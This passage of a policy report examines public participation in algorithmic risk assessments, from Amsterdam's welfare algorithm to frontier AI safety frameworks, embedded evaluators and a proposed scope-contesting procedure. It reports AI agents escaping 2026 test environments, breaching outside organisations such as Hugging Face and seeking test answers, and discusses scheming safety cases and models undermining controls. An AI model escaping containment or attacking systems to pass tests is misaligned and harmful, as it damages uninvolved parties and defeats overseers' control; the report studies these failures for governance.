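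The city kept the project but changed its design, cutting the number of variables and removing age. The journalists and the city both credit the Council with changes to the variables, so this success is well documented. But it isn't clear that the Council widened the assessment, because bias was already in scope when the Council objected to it. The developers had already shown the Council a bias analysis.

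The argument about proportion seems to have had less effect. The city's goals for its pilot were to detect unlawful applications more effectively, reduce false alarms, reduce bias and make decisions easier to explain. A model could meet all four and still use more personal data than the problem justified. The city may have considered proportion elsewhere, since *Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official Dutch entry for Smart Check, lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment.

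In May 2022 the developers found that their first model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. They adjusted the training data until Dutch and non-Dutch applicants were equally likely to be wrongly flagged. In the pilot, which ran from April to August 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often.

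The two accounts disagree about how well it worked. According to the city, the model appeared to do better than the old method and raised fewer false alarms. The journalists report that it flagged more people than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. Their account is probably more reliable because they had obtained several versions of the model and data on real applicants.

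Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The Participation Council had asked for this 20 months earlier, but it is hard to show that its advice caused the decision. Groot Wassink's stated reason was that the city could not rule out discrimination, and the city had learned this from the pilot. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, had recommended earlier that month that the city stop. A recent national scandal may also have influenced the decision. Nearly 35,000 parents had been wrongly accused of fraud under a childcare benefits system that used an algorithm, and the Dutch government had resigned over this in 2021.

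When the project ended, the city went back to relying on its human caseworkers, although its tests had shown that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the Participation Council, said the council had always considered the existing system discriminatory. The city promised a report on bias among caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025. A proper study of the caseworkers would give the city a baseline for comparison with any future model.

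The journalists also found that Smart Check was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children. The city confirmed that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. The Council had received a detailed presentation, but the journalists could run the model themselves.

### Whether child-welfare prediction should exist

Many US child-welfare agencies use models that estimate from government records how likely a family is to neglect or abuse a child. The estimates help staff decide which families to investigate. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) asked people with experience of these agencies whether such models should exist at all.

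The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people, mostly caseworkers and parents whose families had dealt with the agencies. They recruited some through contacts in social work and others through an organisation for affected parents. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and twenty minutes in which everyone wrote down ideas for changing the models or the wider system. Two workshops were for parents only, to avoid conflicts with caseworkers. The groups compiled shared lists of ideas without having to agree on them.

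Of the 32 people who answered a survey question about current models, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Surveys before and after the workshops showed no significant change in opinion, so the researchers probably did not talk anyone into these views. But recruiting through a parents' organisation may well have attracted critics of the agencies. The participants included only one former foster child and one adoptee, and the study excluded everyone under 18. It therefore barely represented the children whom the models are supposed to protect, who have the most to lose if an agency overlooks a dangerous home.

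The participants' most useful contributions came from knowing how the agencies behave. Some models count a family's use of public services. Several participants explained that families with more contact with services get reported more often, so they may hide their problems instead of asking for help. One mother had called a domestic violence hotline, and the agency investigated her and removed her child. These accounts give an assessor a specific causal path to study.

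Others questioned what the data measured. A participant who ran a private child-welfare agency argued that six past cases against a family show six occasions when the authorities failed to help. She and others wanted to use the records to evaluate agencies and their staff. Participants also suggested giving money directly to families and building a tool that would tell people required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers, when a report is unnecessary.

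The researchers worked independently of any agency, which left them free to ask whether the models should exist. In an earlier study, Brown and colleagues had worked with an agency that was developing a model, and asked about particular design choices. But independence also meant that no agency had committed to considering the results. Some participants doubted that the researchers were independent, although the researchers had told everyone that no agency was involved. One suspected that the study would help the models' inventors anticipate objections.

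People can try to stop a system without being invited to discuss it. Stapleton and colleagues mention a group of parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, who organised against an algorithm for predicting which children might enter the juvenile justice system, and blocked it.

Such groups may still need help with the technical questions. In *An Algorithmic Equity Toolkit for Technology Audits by Community Advocates and Activists*, Katell, Dailey and colleagues (2019) describe materials they developed with community organisations in Seattle. They had planned to write mainly for government staff, but a civil rights organisation persuaded them to write for community advocates, which changed who would be asking the questions.

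In earlier research, the team found that Seattle officials did not regard any of their surveillance technologies as algorithmic, even though several used machine learning. Officials won't assess an algorithm they don't think they have, so the toolkit starts with a flowchart for recognising such systems. It then provides questions about two kinds of failure: technical errors, such as a false match in facial recognition, and discrimination by a system that is working as intended.

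### Surveys and rankings of AI risks in general

Workshops are slow and usually small. Paying people online to comment on AI systems is faster, and *Crowdsourcing Impacts* (Barnett and Diakopoulos, 2022) tested whether it produces useful lists of effects. The study used data on 745 algorithms in US government that another project had collected to help journalists find stories. Up to five paid raters had read a short description of each algorithm, scored its potential to harm society, and explained their score.

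The researchers discarded explanations that gave no real reason, which left 2,560. They used a language model to sort these into topics, then grouped the topics by hand into 21. On average, one rater raised three topics, two raters together raised five, and five together raised 8.7. In one case, an algorithm picked factories for safety inspections. Some raters pointed out that if it closed factories unnecessarily, workers could lose their jobs and health insurance, and their mental health might suffer.

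This supports asking several people instead of one, but the figures overstate the number of harms. Three of the 21 topics only record whether a comment was positive, neutral or negative, and others include benefits such as efficiency. The raters also missed some important matters, such as who would be accountable for a bad decision and how an algorithm might gradually change society. Barnett and Diakopoulos think different questions might have led the raters to mention these.

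The researchers did not compare the raters' comments with the designers' own assessments, so the study can't show that lay people found something the experts had missed. For example, the designers of the factory algorithm may already have thought about job losses. No developer took part, and the systems were already in use.

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) asked about use instead of harms. They recruited 197 people online, balanced the sample by ethnicity and age, and paid participants $12 an hour. Each person considered five possible AI systems and said whether anyone should develop them. About half considered systems that would do a job, such as a lawyer's, and the rest considered personal health tools.

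The researchers scored each yes as 1 and each no as −1. The average scores correspond to about 84 per cent approval for the health tools and 59 per cent for the systems that would do a job. Only 38 per cent approved of an AI primary school teacher. People split almost evenly on the AI lawyer, and anyone who saw only its average score of 0.04 could easily mistake that split for indifference.

Such results depend on who takes part. Women and other non-male participants were less favourable, as were people who knew more about AI ethics, while frequent users of generative AI were more favourable. A company that surveyed its own customers would probably get a more favourable answer than one that surveyed the public.

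The most useful question for an assessor was what would change people's minds. One participant would accept software that screened applications for government benefits as long as it didn't make the decisions. Another would turn against the AI lawyer if it put too many human lawyers out of work. A developer could test or monitor both conditions. About 53 per cent of the answers concerned how well the system worked and 42 per cent its effects on society, but an AI model classified the answers, and for some categories its classifications only moderately matched those of human readers. Again, no developer took part, so the study did not lead directly to any new test.

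Developers have also consulted the public. In 2023 OpenAI and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked members of the public to rank AI risks. The same year, members of the public helped Anthropic write an experimental "constitution", a set of principles for training a model. A ranking widens a risk assessment only if the developer then studies a risk it had not planned to study. Principles written with the public can change how a model behaves without adding to the list of dangers the developer tests for.

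### Whether participation gives legitimacy without power

Critics say these exercises let organisations claim public support for plans they have already made. Supporters reply that participants notice harms that experts miss. There is little evidence for either view, partly because few of the exercises delivered their results to a developer or agency.

| Exercise | Participants | What they discussed | Who received the result | Recorded effect on a system or assessment |
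|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHS patient workshops | Paid panel of patients and the public | Harms and ways to reduce them | Committee controlling the data | Trial begun; no results in the NHS accounts |
| Amsterdam council | Welfare recipients and representatives | Design and use | City welfare department | Variables removed; pilot went ahead |
| Child-welfare workshops | Affected parents and workers | Use, design and alternatives | Researchers | None; no agency took part |
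| Ratings of government algorithms | Paid online raters | Effects on society | Journalists, then researchers | None; no developer took part |
| Survey on accepting AI | 197 people recruited online | Whether to develop each system | Researchers | None; no developer took part |

Amsterdam is the best evidence for the critics. The manager of the pilot found the city's many consultations encouraging, even though the Council, which represented welfare recipients, had told the city to stop. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), a notice about the project under its Dutch name, credits the Council with "valuable input on the design and use of this algorithm". That wording does not reveal that the Council had asked the city to abandon the algorithm, though the city's longer account reports the advice and the reasons for it plainly. The city had discontinued the Council by 2024, but the account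 gives no reason, so this is not evidence that officials were punishing it.

The supporters' claim is plausible. Mun and colleagues cite earlier work, by some of the same researchers, in which lay people thought of harms that complemented the experts' lists. But testing the claim in a particular case requires the experts' list from before the exercise. The NHS design would provide one. In Amsterdam, the experts were already looking for bias, and the Council named particular variables that could cause it.

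Participants seem to have contributed more by questioning what the system was compared with. Parents asked why agencies should not spend the money on families instead. In Amsterdam, van der Vliet and others thought the city should pay more attention to the rising cost of living, and de Zwart suggested an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A developer that asks only what could go wrong with its product is unlikely to hear suggestions like these, or to have a place in its assessment to record them.

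The critics and supporters can both be right, because participants may discover a serious harm and still have no influence over the decision. Their influence depends partly on whether they control the record of what they said. The Amsterdam council could publish its objection in its own words, and the NHS panellists could correct the note-taker's account. A survey respondent must rely on the researchers to interpret her answer.

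Paul de Koning, who managed the Amsterdam pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right, but people who are asked whether a system should exist must be free to say no, and the Council's members were asked because of their experience of the benefits system. If an organiser has already decided to go ahead and only wants advice on the design, it should say so in the invitation. People who oppose the whole project can then decide whether to take part or campaign against it instead.

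## Who sets the scope of frontier AI assessments now

The companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, decide most of what their own risk assessments cover. Unlike a Canadian department, which has to answer questions somebody else wrote, a frontier developer writes its own, mainly in a safety framework. This is a published policy on which dangers it will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, developers promised to publish such frameworks. Twelve did, but at least six did not. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

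### One release, decision by decision

Suppose a developer has trained a model that writes code and runs it unsupervised, and wants to release it next month. Existing frameworks show the choices the developer would face.

The company first needs a list of dangers. Most frameworks cover two to four, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over the model. If the company lists only the first two, its framework gives nobody a reason to test whether the model is good at manipulating people. Outsiders can read the list, but they can seldom read why something was left off.

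The frameworks also set thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. Eight of the twelve frameworks contain few numbers or none, and rely on phrases such as "meaningful uplift". OpenAI is sometimes more exact. One of its thresholds for self-improving AI is reached when a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months. When a threshold is vague, whoever interprets the test results decides whether it has been reached, and that person normally works for the company.

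The company then chooses which of the versions saved during training, called checkpoints, to test. Until recently, outside testers often got only the final checkpoint, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Apollo evaluates models for developers, so it has an interest in wider access, but its point is sound because a test of the last checkpoint cannot detect something that went wrong months earlier. The company also decides which tools the model may use and how hard the testers will try to bring out its worst behaviour. Five frameworks do not indicate that testers will try as hard as a real attacker would.

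The scope of an assessment also depends on the settings it covers. If the company assesses only the public release, it leaves out the period when its own staff use the model, perhaps with fewer restrictions. SB 53, a 2025 California law, requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they manage the risks of internal use.

To assess misuse, the company has to imagine who might abuse the model and how. Only Meta and xAI publish concrete scenarios or causal paths, so an outsider can't easily tell which attackers the other companies' testers had in mind.

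The choice of who counts as exposed is usually implicit. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. For misuse, xAI sets the threshold at more than a hundred deaths or over a billion dollars in damage. These are reasonable definitions of a catastrophe, but the harm to a small firm whose customer records the model exposes would fall below both thresholds.

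The developer makes all these decisions. Some appear in its framework. Others may appear in a system card, a report released with the model, so outsiders often see them only after testing is over. Sometimes outsiders never see them, as when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share evaluation results.

### How developers score on consulting the public

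One criterion Stelling and colleagues use is whether a developer consults the public or seeks guidance from regulators when deciding how much risk is acceptable. The table gives each company's score on this criterion and on two others related to scope.

| Developer | Consults public or regulators on acceptable risk | Justifies leaving risks out | Looks for unknown risks | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
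| Anthropic | 0% | 25% | 0% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 0% | 50% | 0% | 33% |
| G42 | 0% | 25% | 7% | 24% |
| Meta | 0% | 10% | 0% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 10% | 10% | 0% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| Amazon | 0% | 0% | 10% | 18% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 0% | 10% | 7% | 16% |
| Magic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Naver | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Cohere | 0% | 10% | 0% | 8% |

Google DeepMind received its 10 per cent for saying that it would draw on "relevant high-quality research" and on information shared in industry forums. No developer received any credit for promising to consult the public.

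The scoring system doesn't give consultation much weight either. The criterion's published weight is slightly less than 1 per cent of the overall score, so a developer could reach 99 per cent without consulting anyone. The low totals therefore have other causes, such as vague thresholds and weak independent oversight.

The scores measure what companies promise in their frameworks, which may differ from what they do. OpenAI and Anthropic both ran public exercises in 2023, but a company can stop doing something that isn't in its framework. Anthropic's row is also out of date, because in February 2026 the company replaced the version scored here. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

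For someone contesting a scope, the two middle columns matter at least as much as the first. No framework describes a process for discovering kinds of danger the company had not thought of, and few explain their omissions. Cohere scored only 10 per cent, but it does explain that it left out nuclear weapons and self-replicating AI because studies of those risks use immature methods. An outsider could answer that reason with a better study, but has no reasoning to answer when a company leaves a risk out without comment.

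### Why a general-purpose model is hard to scope

Developers have a partial excuse. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reviewed how well ordinary risk management fits frontier AI models and found problems with the first step, in which an organisation sets the scope.

An assessor usually begins with the intended use, such as carrying oil in the case of a pipeline. A general-purpose model has no single use, and its abilities depend on what people ask it and which tools they connect to it. Its boundaries are also unclear because other firms adapt the model, combine it with their own software and sell the result, so the same firm can be both a user and a producer. No standard method exists for listing who depends on whom, so assessors can miss risks that arise where one firm's product connects to another's.

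It is also hard to list the people a general-purpose model will affect. One standard uses self-driving cars as an example and lists pedestrians, taxi companies, parking enforcers and disability advocates, among others. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know how later products will use it or whom those products will affect.

Criteria for acceptable risk are even harder to set. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. Frontier developers mostly use a model's abilities as a stand-in for risk, which works poorly for harms that ability tests don't reveal, such as violations of fundamental rights. Many also measure only the risk a model adds to a baseline, which may be a competitor's model. If every company does this, the total risk can keep rising while each release appears to add little.

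Unclear boundaries don't excuse the failure to consult affected people. Ziosi and colleagues treat unclear boundaries as a mismatch between frontier AI and established risk management, but they class the problem of involving affected people as a shortcoming in implementation, which means there is already broad agreement about what organisations should do. A developer that can't list everyone its model might harm could still let people who think they are at risk come forward.

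### How OpenAI dropped persuasion

The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, tracked four kinds of danger. One was persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. OpenAI took persuasion off the list in April 2025, saying in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with the danger in other ways, including its rules for how models behave and its restrictions on using them for political campaigning.

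OpenAI published its tests for adding a risk to its list. The risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. This is more than most developers offer, and OpenAI has the highest score in the table for justifying exclusions. But Stelling and colleagues found no explanation of why the excluded categories fail the tests. A political scientist who thinks persuasion passes all five tests has no argument to rebut, and the framework doesn't require OpenAI to reply to her.

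Restrictions on use may protect voters better than a laboratory test would, but OpenAI can't easily tell how strong the restrictions need to be without measuring how persuasive a model is.

xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds, which the final version of August 2025 omitted. Grok 4, released the month before, had already exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks. Outsiders could at least see this change by comparing the two documents. Companies rarely publish a list of changes with reasons, so readers have to find deletions themselves and guess at the motive.

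### People harmed during tests

Frameworks mostly concern what a model might do in use. In 2026, several outside organisations suffered harm from models that developers were still testing.

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of experimental models. About 700 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted about two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

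OpenAI had considered the danger of escape and built controls to keep the models off the internet. But Hugging Face apparently had no say in whether those controls were good enough, although it and its customers bore the consequences when the controls failed. A developer that treats a test only as a way to measure danger can overlook the danger of the test itself. This mistake resembles the one at Trans Mountain, where the regulator assessed the dock but left out the ships.

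OpenAI and Hugging Face also described the damage differently. OpenAI said the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data. Hugging Face counted five affected datasets that belonged to other people. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's might think that no company's customers were affected.

Anthropic had similar failures. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that its Claude models reached the open internet from test environments that should have been sealed, and then got into the real systems of outside organisations. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three organisations were breached. Here too, the people left out owned systems that had no part in the test.

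Both companies then changed how they test. OpenAI said it was building more isolated environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. In August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has investigated OpenAI's incident and begun investigating Anthropic's.

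For the investigation at OpenAI, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent only six days on site over three visits, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI in a separate dispute.) The investigators had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

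These measures should make another escape less likely, or at least easier to notice. But none of them lets the owner of an outside system ask a developer to consider that system before a test begins.

### What the law offers outsiders

Several laws and agreements might help. The table lists them by who can use them.

| Opening | Who may use it | What it compels | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No outsider directly; the EU's AI Office oversees it | Developers that sign must look for systemic risks beyond four named ones | July 2025 |
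| Alert under the EU AI Act | The EU's scientific panel | Nothing automatic; the European Commission may investigate | August 2026, on the Act's original timetable |
| Complaint under the EU AI Act | Companies that build AI products on the model | No particular outcome | August 2026, on the same timetable |
| California's SB 53 | Anyone may report a serious incident; only the attorney general may seek penalties | Large developers must publish a framework and follow it | January 2026 |
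| New York's RAISE Act | State officials | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | January 2027 |
| Embedded evaluators | Organisations that the developer chooses | Whatever the agreement says | October 2026 at Anthropic; November at OpenAI |

The EU code does the most to widen the scope of an assessment. A developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the code and sending the AI Office a framework that meets the code's requirements. Every signatory must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI has signed, so its European assessment must cover manipulation even though its own framework no longer includes persuasion. As in the tanker case, a written definition keeps a topic in scope more reliably than the assessor's judgement does.

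Signatories must also search for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. Outsiders have no right to enforce this duty, but they can send evidence to the AI Office, whose officials may raise it with the developer.

The scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. The Commission may then demand documents or test the model. A member of the public can only try to persuade the panel. Only "downstream providers", companies that have built an AI system on somebody else's model, have the right to complain. They have to explain which provision the developer has broken, so it is not enough to say that the developer overlooked them. Hugging Face could hardly have used this route before July, because the models that attacked it were experimental.

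SB 53 mainly holds developers to their own written frameworks. A company may have to pay up to $1 million for each violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as one. The law therefore gives a cautious company a reason to promise less. Reports from the public go to the state's emergency services office and cover past incidents, not risks that an assessment has missed.

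California has since turned to more general laws. On November 16, 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He is asking a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The state also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of the unfair competition law.

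OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet ruled on the claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The complaint also mentions software repositories, websites and government databases, so it concerns outsiders besides Hugging Face. A court order could protect such organisations without their having to sue, but it would depend on an elected official deciding to act and would come after the harm.

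According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If this is right, the owner of an affected website might have been unable to find out that there was a test to object to. Reporting may be no better in other countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents in fewer than 30 per cent of them.

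### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Both companies then signed an accord at the White House that includes outside assessment, but the accord is voluntary.

Anthropic started first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face as well. Another developer's test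 harmed Hugging Face, and the talks could give it a role in assessing Anthropic.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. The organisations' tasks are narrower than Altman's promise suggested.

- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. The two also plan a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.
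- Apollo will place six people at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as it explains in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
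- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that the main audience for its findings is OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's task comes closest to an independent review of scope, because Transluce can identify what OpenAI's tests miss. But the task covers only one group of tests and lasts less than two months.

Critics object mainly to the limits on access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees "help you find your blind spots", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the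 relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff it has not pre-approved. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI often approves who is on the assessors' teams, and that METR's assessment is described in a footnote as "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems right, since an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to a colleague.

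The rules on publication are better. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may also publish the questions it couldn't assess and explain how any deletions weaken its conclusions. This agreement goes further than the twelve frameworks, none of which contained a promise not to interfere with outside findings. If Apollo published the unanswered questions, other people could ask for those specific questions to be assessed.

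Affected people have no role in these agreements, but they can write to the evaluators. Hugging Face could ask METR to search for attempts to reach outside systems, and METR could agree without OpenAI's approval if the evidence lies within the chosen training run. A voter worried about persuasion would have a harder time. She could write to Transluce, which will check how well OpenAI's tests detect manipulation. But Transluce is studying models that misbehave, and a model that writes persuasive messages for a political campaign may be doing what its user asked, so her concern may fall outside the study.

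## A procedure for contesting the scope of a frontier AI safety case

No frontier developer is known to let outsiders contest the scope of a safety case while it can still change. Ziosi and colleagues list the underlying difficulty, turning affected people's advice at the planning stage into concrete action on risk, among the field's open problems. But researchers have published proposals for parts of a procedure, and other fields have tried most of the rest. A developer could combine them in eight steps:

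1. Publish a draft scope, including what it leaves out and why.
2. Notify groups that the model is likely to affect.
3. Pay some of them to take part.
4. Take requests on a fixed form.
5. Answer every request.
6. Send disputes to an independent reviewer.
7. Record the final scope in the safety case.
8. Reopen the scope when stated events occur.

Nobody has tested these steps together. Each has a precedent, but the precedents relied on conditions that may not hold for a model that unknown people use worldwide.

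### Public comments on reactor designs

The closest precedent for the whole procedure is the UK's process for public comments on nuclear reactor designs. A company that wants to sell a reactor in the UK can ask regulators to assess the design before anyone has chosen a site, so the design, like a frontier model, has no neighbours yet. Under the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023), the company publishes its safety case online, leaving out any secret information, and anyone may comment. The company numbers each comment, aims to reply within 30 days and copies the reply to the regulators. If it considers a comment irrelevant, the regulators decide whether it must answer.

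People get replies, but there is little sign that their comments change anything. One reactor design, the UK HPR1000, drew more than 70 responses over nearly four years, and earlier designs drew similar numbers, according to *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*, a press release from Bradwell B, a proposed power station in Essex. The companies behind the reactor say in *Common comment themes* that they answered every comment. Their summary explains the design at length but doesn't mention any change made because of a comment. They ruled comments about the Essex site out of scope and left them for a later stage.

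*Evaluation of the consultation and engagement on the Generic Design Assessment* (Icarus Collective, 2018) found the same pattern when the regulators consulted on another reactor. Much of the feedback concerned particular sites or nuclear policy. The consultation built trust in the regulators more than it informed their assessments.

These results suggest that a frontier developer should consult on the scope itself before it writes the safety case. It also has less excuse than a reactor designer for putting concerns off, because a reactor design goes through another public consultation once it has a site, while a coding model may go on sale in a hundred countries on the day of its release.

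### From a draft scope to a request

Drug assessment offers a good example of how to publish a draft scope. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review (ICER), a US body that assesses whether new treatments are fairly priced, posts a draft scope naming the treatments, patients and outcomes it will study. People have 15 business days to comment, according to ICER's *Manufacturer Engagement Guide* (2025). ICER then publishes the comments and a revised scope (*How to Share Your Lived Experience*, 2023). This works partly because a drug has a stated use and a known group of patients. A general-purpose model has neither, so its developer would have to describe settings instead: which version of the model is used, with which tools, and by whom during testing, internal use and release.

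Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro left parts of its scope unclear. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Barrett and colleagues (2026) reviewed the argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They could not tell how much harm counted as severe, whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

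A draft scope should settle such points and, for each omission, give a reason that somebody could dispute. DeepMind concentrated on two abilities because, it argued, a misaligned model could do severe harm only if it understood its own situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled humans. Because DeepMind gave this reason instead of just writing "out of scope", Barrett and colleagues could reply that a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024 without any stealth.

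Notifying people is harder because a developer has no way to list everyone its model will affect, whereas a US agency advised to write to every landowner beside a site can use a map. *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024) suggests a way to narrow the search. It proposes organising participation one domain at a time, in a layer between the general model and finished products, and letting bodies such as non-profits, local governments or unions run it. For a coding agent, the developer could write to the foundations behind widely used free software, to sites that host code, and to associations of hospitals and banks. This would reach people who already belong to an organisation, but the developer would have to rely on a public notice for everyone else, so the condition is only partly met.

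Paying people to participate worked in the Mackenzie Valley because the money came early and the judge was willing to hear about new subjects. Frontier developers can afford similar grants, but a three-week comment period leaves no time to apply for one. The developer should therefore pay into a fund before the comment period opens and let an outside body choose the recipients. That body will still struggle to find the right people, because it has no list of those affected either.

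The request form can borrow from work on reporting faults in AI systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, and only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously. People who report faults wanted short forms, while the companies and agencies receiving them wanted enough detail to act on. The form proposed in *FLARE-AI* has six required fields and shows further questions only when earlier answers make them relevant. It can also send one report to several developers, which would help someone whose worry applies to every coding agent on the market.

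Longpre and colleagues designed their form for models already in use, so a scope request needs somewhat different fields:

- who may be harmed, and how the model could cause it
- where the draft scope leaves this out
- what evidence suggests that it could happen
- what the developer should study, and what result should change its plans
- who is paying the sender, if anyone

ICER's *Respond to Our Work* (2023) limits comments on a draft scope to three pages, and a similar limit would keep requests readable. An online form works equally well in different countries if the developer translates it. People can't try a model before its release, so the procedure must let them rely on what earlier models did.

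### From a request to a safety case

The developer should answer each request by adding the item to the scope, saying where the safety case already covers it, or refusing it with a reason. It should publish these answers before the new tests start. In the British reactor process, the regulators see both the comment and the reply, which gives the company a reason to answer properly. That process receives few comments, but a well-known AI model could attract thousands, so the developer would have to group identical requests and publish one answer to each distinct request.

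Even if assessors reliably respond to comments, they may not act on them. *Responding to Stakeholder Input*, by the patient advocacy group PIPC, reports an analysis of four ICER assessments in which ICER acknowledged more than 95 per cent of the comments but incorporated only 27 per cent. That may be a reasonable rate, since many comments are presumably wrong, but anyone who measured only acknowledgements would overestimate how much the comments influenced the assessments.

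Disputes therefore need a reviewer who can overrule the developer. The UK regulators can do this because they have legal authority over the reactor company. No regulator rules on outsiders' requests to frontier developers, so a developer would have to bind itself by contract, as Woodfibre did with the Squamish Nation. The reviewer should not depend on the developer for other business.

The reviewer also needs wording to apply. First Nations won the Trans Mountain tanker case largely because a statute defined the project. A developer could publish a rule such as this one:

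> A matter belongs in the safety case if testing, using or releasing the model could plausibly cause it, if it could do serious harm to anyone, and if studying it could change a claim, a safeguard or the decision to release.

With this rule, the reviewer can decide what the developer must study without deciding whether the model is safe enough. The reviewer's workload should be manageable, because ruling on a handful of written disputes takes far less work than checking a whole argument. Six people spent about four person-months over three months reviewing DeepMind's safety case, but very early on they found some grounds for sending it back.

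Recording the scope matters because developers can forget or drop what they have agreed to study. Surrey's council asked for an assessment of the emissions from burning Horse Hill's oil, then accepted a study that left them out. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that a company's register of risks record its scope and assumptions, how the company identified each risk, and every later change. The safety case should also link each added matter to a claim, a test and a result, and list the exclusions beside its main conclusion.

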